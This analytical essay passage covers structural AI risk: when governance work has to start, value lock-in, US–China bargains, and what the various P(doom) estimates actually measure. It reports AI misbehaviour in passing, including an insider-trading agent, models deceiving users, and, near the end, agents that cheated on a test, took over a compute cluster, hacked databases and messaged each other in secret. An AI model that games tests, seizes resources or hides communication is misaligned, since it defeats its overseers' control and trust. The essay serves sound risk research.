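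Greenblatt and Christiano have the stronger argument about total disempowerment, because their opponents still lack a concrete account of how it would happen. But Greenblatt and Christiano have not shown that loyal AI would protect people who own little and have no authority over others. What happens to those people depends on whether they still have votes, rights and enforceable agreements when AI advisers arrive.

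## Which structural problems cannot be left until later

An AI adviser can help only with decisions that are still open when it becomes available. Someone who expects aligned AI to be excellent at designing institutions can therefore still think that work on some structural problems has to start now, and the dispute is then about which ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the argument that only alignment needs work now, but they agree that waiting is often sensible. For example, if AI will soon find medicines much faster than people can, a chemist who screens compounds by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They also describe conditions under which waiting fails, and any structural problem can be tested against these conditions.

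### When waiting fails

Waiting fails if a structural problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. The clearest case is a seizure of power. If a group uses AI well short of superintelligence to take over a country or an AI company, it will also control the more capable systems built later, so those systems cannot restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before takeover by misaligned AI, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some. Public debate may face a similar problem if AI that can distort it comes before AI that can competently limit the distortion.

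People can sometimes postpone a structural problem. For example, governments could agree that nobody may send probes to settle other star systems for now, and decide who gets which systems once they have better advice. Somebody would still have to negotiate that agreement early.

Waiting can also fail because people are setting precedents now for problems that will arrive later. Governments are working out norms for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how large their drone armies become. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

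Some remedies take years, even with good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological change in a decade. At that pace, a four-year presidential term would contain forty years of change, and the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would be compressed into 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI might draft a treaty in minutes, but ministers would still have to understand it, trust it and persuade their parliaments. Choosing ministers and company heads is also slow, so elections and appointments made before the period of rapid change largely determine who is in charge during it.

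Finally, early work affects when AI advice becomes available, how the AI behaves and who gets to use it. If researchers collect data now, developers could train an adviser for a particular field a few months sooner, which might matter a great deal when everything else is moving fast. Civil servants in sensitive areas of the American and British governments cannot easily use the best models, and changing that means revising procurement rules and training staff. Developers decide whether a model flatters a politician or questions the politician's plan, and they must also decide what it should do if a president orders something that may violate the constitution. Companies could reserve their best systems for a few leaders or make them widely available. Greenblatt forecasts that powerful people will ask their AI where things are heading, which assumes that many of them will have access to an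 honest one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly defer work on nanotechnology and on technology that reshapes human preferences, because they expect both to arrive late. They still want a few people to develop expertise in both areas.

The tests are easy to pass, since almost every problem involves a slow institution or a precedent. They show that waiting has a downside, but they cannot rank the problems. The argument from precedent also holds only if the precedent lasts until it matters.

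### A bargain that expires

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a veil of ignorance, a phrase from political philosophy for choosing rules before learning one's own position. In their example, the United States and China agree that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a side would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them.

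The two options give the same share on average, so which one a side prefers depends on how much it values each extra bit of power. Suppose value rises with the square root of a side's share, so that a quarter of all power is half as good as having everything. For the weaker side, a sure 20 percent is then worth about 45 percent as much as total control, while a 20 percent chance of total control is worth 20 percent as much. The stronger side also does better with a sure share, because a sure 80 percent is worth about 89 percent as much as total control, while an 80 percent chance of winning is worth 80 percent as much.

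On the same assumption, the table shows which shares for the weaker side would leave both sides at least as well off as racing.

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Largest share the stronger side would give it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The opportunity shrinks gradually as one side pulls ahead. A weaker side with a one-in-five chance of winning could obtain up to 36 percent, but with a one-in-twenty chance it could get less than 10 percent. Once one side is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to offer anything.

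The result depends on what leaders want. If a leader values the last tenth of all power as much as the first, a sure 20 percent is no better than a 20 percent chance of having it all. A deal can still help both sides if the race is dangerous. With a 10 percent chance that racing destroys everything, the weaker side expects 18 percent from racing and the stronger side 72, which leaves 10 percent for a deal to divide. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each side believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 64 percent under the square-root assumption, and no division can satisfy both.

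Even if both sides like a deal beforehand, the winner has a reason to break it afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard, though they hope AI will help. So while the outcome is uncertain, leaders would need to agree on both the shares and a means of enforcement that the loser could still use after losing, such as inspection of each other's data centres.

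The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. People who later see that they could be in that group will have reason to resist limits they would accept now.

### Why an early choice might last

Many rules survive because they become more expensive to change. In the 1990s, engineers saw that internet addresses would run out and designed a new addressing system, but much of the internet still uses the old one because so much equipment depends on it. Standards for how AI agents identify and pay each other could become just as hard to replace. Rules also give the companies that rely on them a reason to defend them. For example, a company that invests in space mining under one country's law will lobby to keep that law.

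The best systematic evidence suggests a more ordinary reason, which is that policy choices tend to last. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, traced more than 800 state policies in the United States that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. A policy that wins 51 percent of the vote is usually much like one that wins 49 percent, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote itself. A century later, just under 80 percent of the narrowly approved policies were in force, against just under 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones.

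Freitas-Groff found no sign that passing a policy increases support for it. The explanation that best fit the evidence was that people stop paying attention after the vote. This counts somewhat against the theory that rules last because interests form around them, at least for ordinary state policies. It also means that failure to act can last, and more than 60 percent of the narrowly rejected policies were still not in force a hundred years later.

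AI policy may be less durable than this. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when public interest could be expected to grow after the vote, and found some evidence that rejected measures return in weaker form when their terms are easy to negotiate. Interest in AI is growing, and most AI rules are negotiable. An early AI law might therefore have a smaller lasting effect than an obscure state law from 1920, because more people will keep trying to change it.

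AI could also provide new ways to make a rule last. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how this could be done with AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. It calls a feature of society locked in once its range of plausible outcomes has become much smaller. William MacAskill summarises the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would write a constitution and train an AI to understand and enforce it. It would then make every military and police system obey that AI, and store copies in several places. As the systems learned and changed, the power would reload the original copy to check that they still had the original goals. MacAskill compares this to having James Madison and Alexander Hamilton available to settle disputes over the American constitution. Two countries could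 enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's systems were loyal to the treaty.

This method removes several things that have ended regimes. A stored copy of a founder does not die, or reinterpret the founder as successors do. Loyal machines would not rebel as officials and soldiers do. Invasion could still end such a regime, unless it ruled the whole world or defence had become much easier than attack.

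The method, like an AI-enabled coup, works only if someone has solved intent alignment, so solving alignment could allow other choices to be made permanent. This is a reason to care about who makes those choices, and on what terms, before alignment is solved.

A ruler may not need this technology at the start. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders use each period in power to secure a longer one. A government with a 10 percent chance of losing power in each decade has only a 12 percent chance of lasting two centuries. But if each decade in power halves the risk for the next, the chance that it never loses power is about 81 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a short period of entrenchment could matter so much. The argument depends on the risk continuing to fall, however. Past dictators also tried to make their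 hold on power more secure each decade, and most of their regimes still ended.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that MacAskill combined two different processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, competition in a stable world gradually selects the fittest values. If the danger is a single power, early rules that prevent anyone from gaining that position could have permanent effects. If competition selects the values, it may erode any precedent that makes its followers less competitive. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his case for the importance of this century and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* gives a more definite mechanism, but it shows only that permanent rules may become possible, not that the rules people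 write today will be permanent.

### How far ahead to start

Even if early choices last, research on them can begin too soon. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that risks are harder to see clearly the further away they are in time. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong one, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

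He found four reasons to do some work early. Changing direction is worth more before people have gone far the wrong way. Skills and influence pay off for longer if people acquire them sooner. Work that attracts more workers can multiply the total effort. And some projects have many stages that must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper.

When Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and a subgroup of leading researchers gave it an even chance by 2050, so he had 25 to 35 years in mind. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, which Shah and colleagues consider plausible, only about four years remain. A movement that grows 20 percent a year would be more than 200 times larger after 30 years, if nothing stopped it, but only about twice as large after four. The danger is also easier to see when it is closer. Both changes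 favour specific research, on alignment and on institutions, over building a movement.

Ord was least sure how many years to add for work that has to be done in stages. His examples from business suggested a couple of years at most. Institutions probably need longer, because a new regulator requires a law, a budget, staff and some experience with real cases, and adding people doesn't shorten every stage. If all the stages together take five years and powerful AI is four years away, work started now would finish a year late, though completing part of it may still be better than doing none.

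### Do norms really set early?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the usual example of an early rule that lasted. It forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this two years before anyone landed on the Moon, when neither could be sure of getting there first, so the treaty also resembles the bargain behind a veil of ignorance. A UN official quoted in Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026) considers the space treaties of that era more relevant than ever.

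Countries have, in effect, kept the treaty's rule against claiming celestial bodies, but they disagree about whether taking minerals from one counts as claiming it. Luxembourg, the United States, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil have adopted or begun drafting their own laws on space resources. The National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025) records that some governments consider laws allowing commercial extraction a breach of the treaty, while others defend them as compatible with it.

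Acting early was not enough for a later space agreement. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for an international system to manage their use. Neither superpower joined, although no company had mined the Moon then and none has since. The 1967 treaty required countries to give up something they could not yet do and left open how any future profits would be divided, whereas the 1979 agreement pointed to a division that the strongest countries could expect to dislike.

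Commitments on AI made since 2023 have a much worse record. The table compares several of them with the 1967 treaty.

| Commitment | Who can undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises a fifth of the computing power it has secured to research on aligning superintelligence, July 2023 | The company | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Anthropic promises to pause if its safeguards fall behind its models, September 2023 | The company | Anthropic adopted a weaker, more conditional promise in February 2026 |
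| US executive order requires developers to report safety tests of powerful models, October 2023 | Any later president | Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The European Parliament and the member governments together | The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Any state may leave, but none can change it for the others | Still in force, with disputes about its meaning |

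The commitments that disappeared fastest were those that one company or one president could cancel. This suggests that an early rule lasts if many parties have to agree to change it, and the people who write a rule can choose to require that. But the comparison is rough. The AI promises restricted things that companies wanted to do straight away, under heavy competition, whereas the treaty's signatories gave up very little for decades. The cases also aren't a fair sample of all rules, though they are enough to refute the claim that norms for a new technology generally set early and stay set.

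### Rules that are forming now

The space talks are the easiest case to check because MacAskill and Moorhouse gave a date for them. A UN working group is drafting principles for the use of space resources. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the group planned in April 2026 to hold up to six extra meetings and to reach consensus by 2027. A UN space conference could then endorse the principles. Organisers hope to open it in Vienna on 12 July 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Space Hotline and the SG Race*. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* describes this as preparation for a later legal framework, so even if the talks succeed, they would produce recommendations rather than a new treaty.

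Success is far from certain. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that governments could not agree in June to hold the conference in 2027. The committee responsible has 110 member states and acts only if none objects. It also failed to adopt a report of its session, which left it without an agreed agenda for the next year. One dispute was over whether to keep using the term "developing countries".

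The prediction of major new agreements by around 2027 therefore looks doubtful, which weakens the argument that researchers have to influence a treaty immediately or miss their chance for decades. But national laws continue to set precedents while the committee is deadlocked. The consensus rule that protects the 1967 treaty from bad changes also prevents good ones, so an AI treaty with the same rule would be hard to update as well as hard to destroy.

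Developers' codes for model behaviour, by contrast, are easy to change. OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in May 2024 and substantially rewrote it in February 2025 without needing anyone's permission. OpenAI kept a ranking in which its own rules override the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions override the user's. Many products now depend on this order, so it may be much harder to change than any particular rule about what a model may say.

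MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that norms for the character of today's models will carry over to superintelligent advisers. This is reasonable for the broad structure of those norms, but much less so for the details. That the structure may last is also a reason to examine it closely now. A ranking that places the company first works well for blocking dangerous requests, but offers no protection if the company's leaders try to take power. A published code would help rival countries trust each other's systems only if outsiders could verify that the models follow it.

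In September 2025 California, the most populous state, adopted a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar law in December. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so their survival depends partly on the courts and Congress. Publishing a framework began as a voluntary practice at a few companies in 2023. Anthropic has since weakened the commitments in its framework, while California has made having one a legal requirement. A precedent can apparently last in form after its content has changed, which makes it more important to write enforceable content into the law itself.

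### The difficulty of choosing well early

The British scholar David Collingridge set out the main argument against early rules in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but know too little about its effects to choose well. By the time they understand the effects, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. An early rule can therefore shape a technology for a long time, which makes a good rule valuable and a bad one dangerous.

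Rules for AI could easily lock in a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that giving each AI system a vote would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. The rule might still seem fair if AI systems turn out to have morally important interests. A government that wrote it into a constitution, and had loyal AI enforce it, might never be able to correct the error.

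A simple calculation shows how much the possibility of correction matters. Suppose a good rule is worth 1, a bad rule is worth -1, and having no rule is worth 0. Suppose also that legislators choose well 60 percent of the time if they act now, and 90 percent of the time if they wait and still have the chance to act.

- If an early rule is permanent, acting now is worth 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.8 if the chance to act is certain to remain, so waiting is better as long as that chance has more than a 25 percent probability of surviving.
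- If later legislators would replace half of all bad early rules with good ones, acting now is worth 0.6. Waiting is then better only if the chance to act has more than a 75 percent probability of surviving.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they can later correct. For AI, this favours temporary bans on irreversible acts, fixed dates for review, and rules that take effect only under stated conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, for instance, that limits on claiming resources in space could begin once the space economy reaches 1 percent of Earth's economy. But a government can keep renewing a power that was supposed to be temporary, so review dates protect people only if someone outside the body that holds the power can refuse to renew it. An emergency body with control over all advanced AI could begin the entrenchment that MacAskill describes.

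The dilemma counts against early legislation more than against early research. A study of how inspectors could verify a treaty does not bind anyone, and it reduces the ignorance that makes early rules risky. Research can still be wasted on the wrong problem, as Ord warned, but that is much easier to recover from than a bad constitution.

### Which problems pass the tests

Researchers have strong reason to work on a structural problem now if a specific opportunity to address it will probably be gone before AI can give good advice, and if early work can use that opportunity without locking in details that nobody yet understands. In most problems, only some parts meet both conditions.

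| Problem | What may be lost by waiting | What can probably wait |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power with obedient AI | Broad support for limits, and soldiers and officials who can refuse orders | Rules for kinds of AI that do not exist yet |
| Rivalry between the United States and China | Uncertainty about who will win | The exact division of benefits |
| Access to AI advice | Time to train officials and change procurement rules | Most of the advice itself |
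| Ownership of resources in space | The chance to agree on limits before countries and companies make large claims | A complete system of property law |
| Incomes after automation | Voters' power to demand a share | The design of taxes and payments |
| Nanotechnology and preference-shaping technology | A little time to develop expertise | Most of the work |

A seizure of power is the clearest case of a structural problem that cannot wait, because later AI could not undo it. Banning secret loyalties in military AI also carries little of the risk Collingridge saw in regulating a technology before its effects are known, since it is hard to imagine an honest government regretting the ban.

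Incomes after automation are the hardest problem to classify as urgent or deferrable. Designing a tax system seems like work that can wait, because an aligned AI could probably do it better than today's economists and tax laws are easy to amend, but voters can get a good design enacted only while governments still depend on them. Researchers who want to leave economic policy until later therefore have reason to study now how quickly that dependence is disappearing and which laws would preserve it.

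## What the probability estimates measure

A problem's urgency also depends on how likely it is to end badly. Many researchers have estimated the probability of AI takeover or extinction, and a few have estimated the probability of disaster from structural causes. The estimates vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

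Estimates differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for these estimates, can refer to everyone dying, AI systems taking control, or ordinary people losing any say in their future. An estimate can cover ten years or all time, and can assume that governments step in or that nobody does. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore give very different numbers.

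### Takeover and extinction

In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano described a takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. This definition does not require extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

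He said there is a "high risk" of takeover within three years, but gave no number. He also said takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. That second estimate was conditional and had no deadline, so he did not predict a 50 percent chance of takeover by 2029. He hopes the real probability is much lower than 50 percent, because people will probably take more care than that. He also said that there is no model or set of past cases to calculate from, and that any figure is somebody's subjective opinion.

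Christiano told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so the remark, taken literally, implies that most of them have a more than 25 percent chance of dying this way. A takeover that killed everyone would need a probability above 25 percent to create that risk, and one that killed only half of all people would need a probability above 50 percent, which is more than his figure for the most reckless path. Either he expects a takeover to kill most people or he was speaking loosely.

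*What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. This is a narrower event than AI takeover, which Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, put at about 35 percent within ten years.

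Other people attach explicit conditions to their estimates. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) does not see how the probability of extinction could be below 25 percent on the current trajectory. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with heavy investment in safety and enough political will for international coordination. The article also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, a description broad enough to include a dictatorship run with obedient AI.

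### The case that alignment is nearly solved

Some researchers had become much more optimistic by early 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and the safety organisation FAR.AI, left his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He explained why in the essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, arguing that developers are already achieving intent alignment.

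One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an experiment in which an AI trading agent bought shares on inside information after its colleagues had pressed it for results. He thought the agent had reasonably inferred that its managers wanted the trade. The rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0 percent when the instructions clearly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100 percent when they clearly encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the share of lies fell from 25 to 5 percent. He also pointed out that models' written reasoning was mostly honest and that nobody had caught them scheming to take over the world. He expected that developers could fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model would be far enough ahead to seize control.

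Garriga-Alonso gave no probability, and his conclusion was about what one additional researcher should work on, not the whole field. He thought alignment was on track partly because Anthropic was working on it well, and that it would be terrible if everyone quit. His list of problems to work on next includes preventing anyone from becoming "God-Emperor Forever", stopping economic incentives from destroying everything people value, animal suffering, bioterrorism and the welfare of digital minds. If he is right about alignment, the case for structural research is stronger.

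In January 2026, David Dalrymple lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He was then a programme director at ARIA, a British government research agency, where he worked on mathematical guarantees for AI safety. By July his estimate was below 5 percent, down from somewhere in the seventies in 2022, he said in *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

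Dalrymple's main reason was that leading models seemed to have grasped what it means to be good. In *Dialogue*, published under his online name, Davidad, he said this happened between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He had once feared that AI could acquire strategic skill without any moral understanding, as the game-playing program AlphaZero had. He now thinks the most efficient way to acquire such skill involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones. Gabriel Alfour, the other participant, answered that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt and regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agreed that models still often try to deceive their users, but compared them to a calculus student who understands the concept and still makes mistakes in the exam.

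His evidence comes largely from long conversations with the models. He told the podcast that he cannot pass this evidence on and that listeners should not adopt his conclusion on the strength of his conviction. I take him at his word, so his estimate is interesting mainly for what it includes. He divided the remaining 5 percent into five parts of about 1 percent each:

- He is wrong that AI tends towards wisdom.
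- Solar farms displace the farmland people need for food.
- Somebody uses AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon.
- A country attacks with a military AI that it wrongly believes to be decisive.
- Two strong but violent coalitions go to war.

Only the first is plainly a failure of alignment. The second and fourth come close to textbook structural risks.

Other researchers doubted that the progress would last. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to offset the higher stakes. Danger can therefore increase even as alignment improves. If a model misbehaves half as often per task but people trust it with three times as many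 dangerous tasks, it will do 50% more harm.

### The few numbers for structural routes

Far fewer people have estimated the probability of structural disaster, partly because it is harder to define than a takeover. There is no agreement on how much influence people must lose before they count as disempowered. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by 80,000 Hours, calls some of the mechanisms behind that risk "decently likely", which could mean many different probabilities.

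A participant in the 2025 discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues was more definite, giving about 40 percent to "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. The participant gave takeover about 10 percent. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because for takeover the participant assumed that developers would use measures to contain untrustworthy AI, but made no similar allowance for structural risk. Before accounting for those measures, the participant put scheming AI at 20 percent. If governments and companies could also halve the structural risk by acting in time, it would be 20 percent, twice the figure for takeover instead of four times.

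*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a probability of more than 50 percent that the current trajectory leads to stable autocracy by default. The post includes a simulation in which the chance to intervene closes around 2027. It describes the simulation as likely to be wrong in specific ways and asks for criticism of the assumptions. I would look for errors there too, because a simulation can show what follows from an assumed speed of job loss but not whether that speed is right.

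Critch has given figures for both kinds of disaster. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he gave a roughly 50 percent chance that interactions among many AI systems would cause human extinction some years after developers get individually "safe" systems running. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave 35 percent to loss of control and separately discussed "industrial dehumanization", in which an economy of machines gradually stops supporting human life. According to Dalrymple, Critch's estimate was also between 70 and 80 percent in 2022, had fallen below 50 percent overall by July 2026, and mostly reflected a worry that humans would fail to coordinate.

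The table sets out what each number covers.

| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None given | Developers build AI as fast and easily as they can | About 50% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | None given | About 35% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given | Over 10% |
| Dickens, March 2026 | Extinction | None given | Current trajectory | At least 25% |
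| Greenblatt | Existential catastrophe from misalignment | None given | Political will and heavy investment in safety | 7% |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Extinction caused by AI | None given | No further progress on alignment | 5–8% |
| Participant in the 2025 discussion | Disempowerment or extreme power concentration | None given | None given | About 40% |
| The same participant | AI takeover | None given | Developers use containment measures | About 10% |
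| *Concentration risk* | Stable autocracy | None given | Current trajectory | Over 50% |
| Critch, 2023 | Extinction from interactions among AI systems | Some years after "safe" AI | Individual systems are safe | About 50% |
| Critch, later post | Loss of control | None given | None given | 35% |

### Putting estimates on a common basis

Shlegeris's 35 percent and Hubinger's 10 percent cover the same ten years and differ mainly because Shlegeris is estimating the chance of an AI takeover and Hubinger the chance of extinction. Comparing them requires a guess about how often a takeover leads to extinction. Greenblatt guesses about 25 percent, and expects a takeover to kill half of all living people on average. Shlegeris mostly agrees with him. A quarter of 35 percent is just under 9 percent, so Shlegeris's estimate for extinction may be close to Hubinger's.

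Multiplying Christiano's 50 percent chance of takeover by Greenblatt's 25 percent gives a 12.5 percent chance of extinction, close to Hubinger's 10 percent. But Christiano's estimate is for the most reckless development, and Hubinger's is not limited to that case. If realistic caution halved the risk of takeover, Christiano's extinction figure would be about 6 percent. The periods do not quite match either, because Greenblatt's 25 percent includes extinction up to 300 years after the takeover. If only half of those extinctions happened within the decade Hubinger's estimate covers, his 10 percent would imply an 80 percent chance of takeover. Hubinger may instead expect a takeover to be deadlier than Greenblatt does.

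Assumptions about policy can affect probability estimates more than differences between the events being estimated. Greenblatt's 7 percent and Christiano's 50 percent could both be right, since the first is based on companies and governments trying very hard and the second on nobody slowing down. Greenblatt thinks "risk is very elastic to how much people try". If so, a single P(doom) number leaves out the most useful information, which is how much the probability would change if people acted differently.

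Most structural risks matter only if misaligned AI has not already taken over. Statisticians who study causes of death call such risks competing risks. A patient who dies of a heart attack at 60 cannot die of cancer at 80, so better heart treatment can increase deaths from cancer without making cancer more dangerous.

Putting Critch's estimates on a common basis can reverse which risk is larger. He attributes extinction to industrial dehumanization only if humans have not lost control of AI first. Suppose his 2023 estimate of 50 percent for structural disaster applies only to futures in which individual AI systems are safe, and his 35 percent for loss of control covers all other futures. The overall probability of structural disaster is then 50 percent of the remaining 65 percent, or 32.5 percent, which is slightly lower than the probability of losing control.

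If alignment research then cut the risk of losing control from 35 to 10 percent, the structural risk would rise from 32.5 to 45 percent, even though institutions had not changed. The total would still fall, from 67.5 to 55 percent. Critch gave these estimates in two different posts, and his wording could also mean that 50 percent was already his overall figure for structural risk, in which case the two risks add up to 85 percent. Without knowing which he meant, a reader can't tell which danger he considered more likely.

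Overlap between categories causes a similar problem. If a general uses AI to stage a coup and the AI later overthrows the general, a forecaster could count the result as power concentration, takeover or both. The same is true of an economy in which people gradually hand over control to systems that turn out to be misaligned. Adding one person's 40 percent for structural disaster to another's 35 percent for takeover would count some of these futures twice.

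People also disagree about what counts as a disaster, and no conversion factor can settle that. Dalrymple considers gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable", on a scale of about a century, but leaves it out of his 5 percent because he doesn't think people need power to flourish. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, he called keeping recognisably human systems in control of the distant future an "anti-goal". Someone who shared all his forecasts but thought people should keep governing themselves would have a P(doom) of nearly 100 percent.

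### What surveys add

In a survey, everyone can at least answer the same question. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) gives the results. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and then divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

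| Scenario | Median probability, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly gains world domination | 10–12.5% |
| Many AI systems seek influence and later fail catastrophically | 10–12.5% |
| AI pursues easily measured goals and people lose influence | 10–12.5% |
| War made worse by AI | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse outside such a war | 10–12.5% |
| Other | 20% |

Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the median estimates were similar across scenarios. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 percent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a dice roll).

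The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50 percent in total. The three separate medians add up to at most 37.5 percent, but the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. The third scenario is close to structural risk if the AI's owners chose those easily measured goals themselves, and counting it as structural would reduce the share for misaligned AI. The survey had no separate option for lasting rule by a small group, or for gradual disempowerment by obedient AI, which few people were discussing by name in 2020.

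The question did not measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. A respondent who put the overall risk at 1 percent could have given the same answer as one who put it at 90 percent.

In a newer survey, from February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They were not asked how this would happen. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One did not count futures in which humans' considered preferences still have a major influence, even if today's kind of humans are gone. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent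 disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people who already took existential risk seriously, and that several schools of thought were poorly represented. Other groups give a wider range of answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and people with good forecasting records, the middle 90 percent of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding the seven people who answered zero.

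A comparison of research priorities most needs forecasts in which the same people estimate the chances of takeover, lasting rule by a small group, and loss of control by all humans, using the same deadline and policy assumptions. So far, neither survey nor any of the individual estimates provides this.

### One attack, two explanations

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came after Garriga-Alonso's essay and Dalrymple's January estimate. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test and ended up taking over the computer cluster that ran it. Christiano thinks a real takeover attempt would unfold much like this. He says the main steps missing were for the agents to see humans as obstacles to overcome and to aim for complete control.

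He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that by September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post from the same month, describes a similar change of view.

The incidents also weakened some of the optimists' evidence. Garriga-Alonso had observed that each new release seemed to cheat less. The agents did not set out to take over the world, but they did go to extreme lengths for a test score. One forecaster became less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, because models had hacked databases and sent each other secret messages while admitting that such acts were wrong. The forecaster called this fairly weak evidence. It counts against Dalrymple's main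 argument, though he could reply that a model can understand goodness well before it reliably acts on it.

Christiano attributes the agents' behaviour to their training. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to pursue high scores, and penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, a more careful company that used the same methods would eventually have the same problem, and the attack is evidence that alignment is hard.

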